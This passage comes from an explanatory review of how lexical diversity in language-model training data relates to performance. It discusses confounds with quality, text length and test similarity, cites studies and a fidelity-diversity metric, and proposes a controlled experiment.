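Elgaar and Amiri trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. Sorted data made training more stable in the smallest models, but the difference from random order was smaller at 410 million parameters. Reversing the order of verb variation, so that the highest scores came first, lost much of the gain in accuracy. They warn that sorting also changes when a model sees each kind of source, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the sources. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more GitHub and Stack Exchange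 text early and more general web pages late.

### What else changes when diversity changes

Quality is the hardest thing to separate from diversity. In *Add-One-In*, a language model picked 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, with instructions to consider both quality and diversity. On average over four benchmark tests, Llama-2-7B scored 43.3 after training on this selection, 42.8 with a random one and 42.2 with the full dataset. These are the average scores of the selected data, including two existing methods, AlpaGasus and IFD, that rank each example on its own without considering diversity:

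| Selection | TTR | MTLD | Quality score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.46 | 7.94 | 2.76 | 1.40 |
| AlpaGasus | 96.07 | 8.05 | 2.97 | 2.03 |
| IFD | 96.05 | 8.04 | 3.13 | 2.46 |
| *Add-One-In* | 96.24 | 8.44 | 3.21 | 2.70 |

Selecting for quality alone also raised TTR and MTLD, so these scores would correlate positively with model performance even if diversity had no effect on it. The lexical differences are tiny, and the MTLD scores mean little because the texts average about 11 tokens.

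Text length is a second problem. In the question-answering data of Zhu and colleagues, the more diverse sets tended to have longer answers, which give a model more tokens to learn from. Two sets with the same number of examples can therefore provide quite different amounts of training. Cutting every text to the same length for scoring doesn't fix this, because the model still trains on the full texts.

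A score can also predict performance because it measures similarity to the test. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a dataset with a reference dataset by asking how far its embeddings would have to move to match the reference. They calculate two costs. The cheaper one, N, moves each point to its nearest reference point. The other, W, also has to spread the points over the reference in the right proportions. Their diversity score is:

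D = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

Here κ is the average distance between two reference points. If a synthetic set covers only a small part of the reference data, N is small but W is large, so D is low. A separate fidelity score, exp(−N/κ), measures how close the synthetic points are to any reference text.

Wang and colleagues generated several sets of school maths problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark, with similar fidelity but increasing diversity. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse sets solved more problems in a held-out test. This is stronger evidence than most because fidelity was held steady. But D measures how well the data covers a chosen reference, so a varied set of poems would score badly on it. Kim and colleagues' cross-entropy score also predicted accuracy, but it measures how closely the data matches the test's word frequencies, not how diverse the data is.

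Most lexical measures give the random-word set an extremely high diversity score, but a model trained on it would learn no grammar. At some point, then, higher scores must go with worse data, and a study of only ordinary datasets won't show where that happens.

### A controlled experiment

A test of whether lexical diversity itself improves training data would start from one pool of texts and build sets with low, medium and high scores. The sets would need to match in:

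- the total number of tokens and the distribution of text lengths, as well as the number of examples
- the mix of sources and topics, because sorting by a word-based score can change both
- the author of the responses and their graded quality
- the share of exact and near-copies, so that the benefit of deduplication doesn't pass for a benefit of richer wording
- the distance from the test data, measured with embeddings or cross-entropy

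The comparison would need several random sets as a baseline, matched in the same way, and several training runs per set. In Yang and colleagues' LLaMA results, four of the diversity-based methods scored within 0.15 points of random selection, three above and one below, so the order could easily change from one run to the next. The comparison would also need to test on tasks from outside the pool, since data that matches one benchmark can raise the score on that benchmark only.

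Researchers would also have to vary requests and responses separately, as Li and colleagues did. Perfect matching may be impossible because a text with more distinct words is often longer or about a different subject. If so, they could rewrite the same texts with a richer or plainer vocabulary and ask readers to check that the meaning and quality stayed the same. Any difference between models trained on the two versions would then come from the wording.
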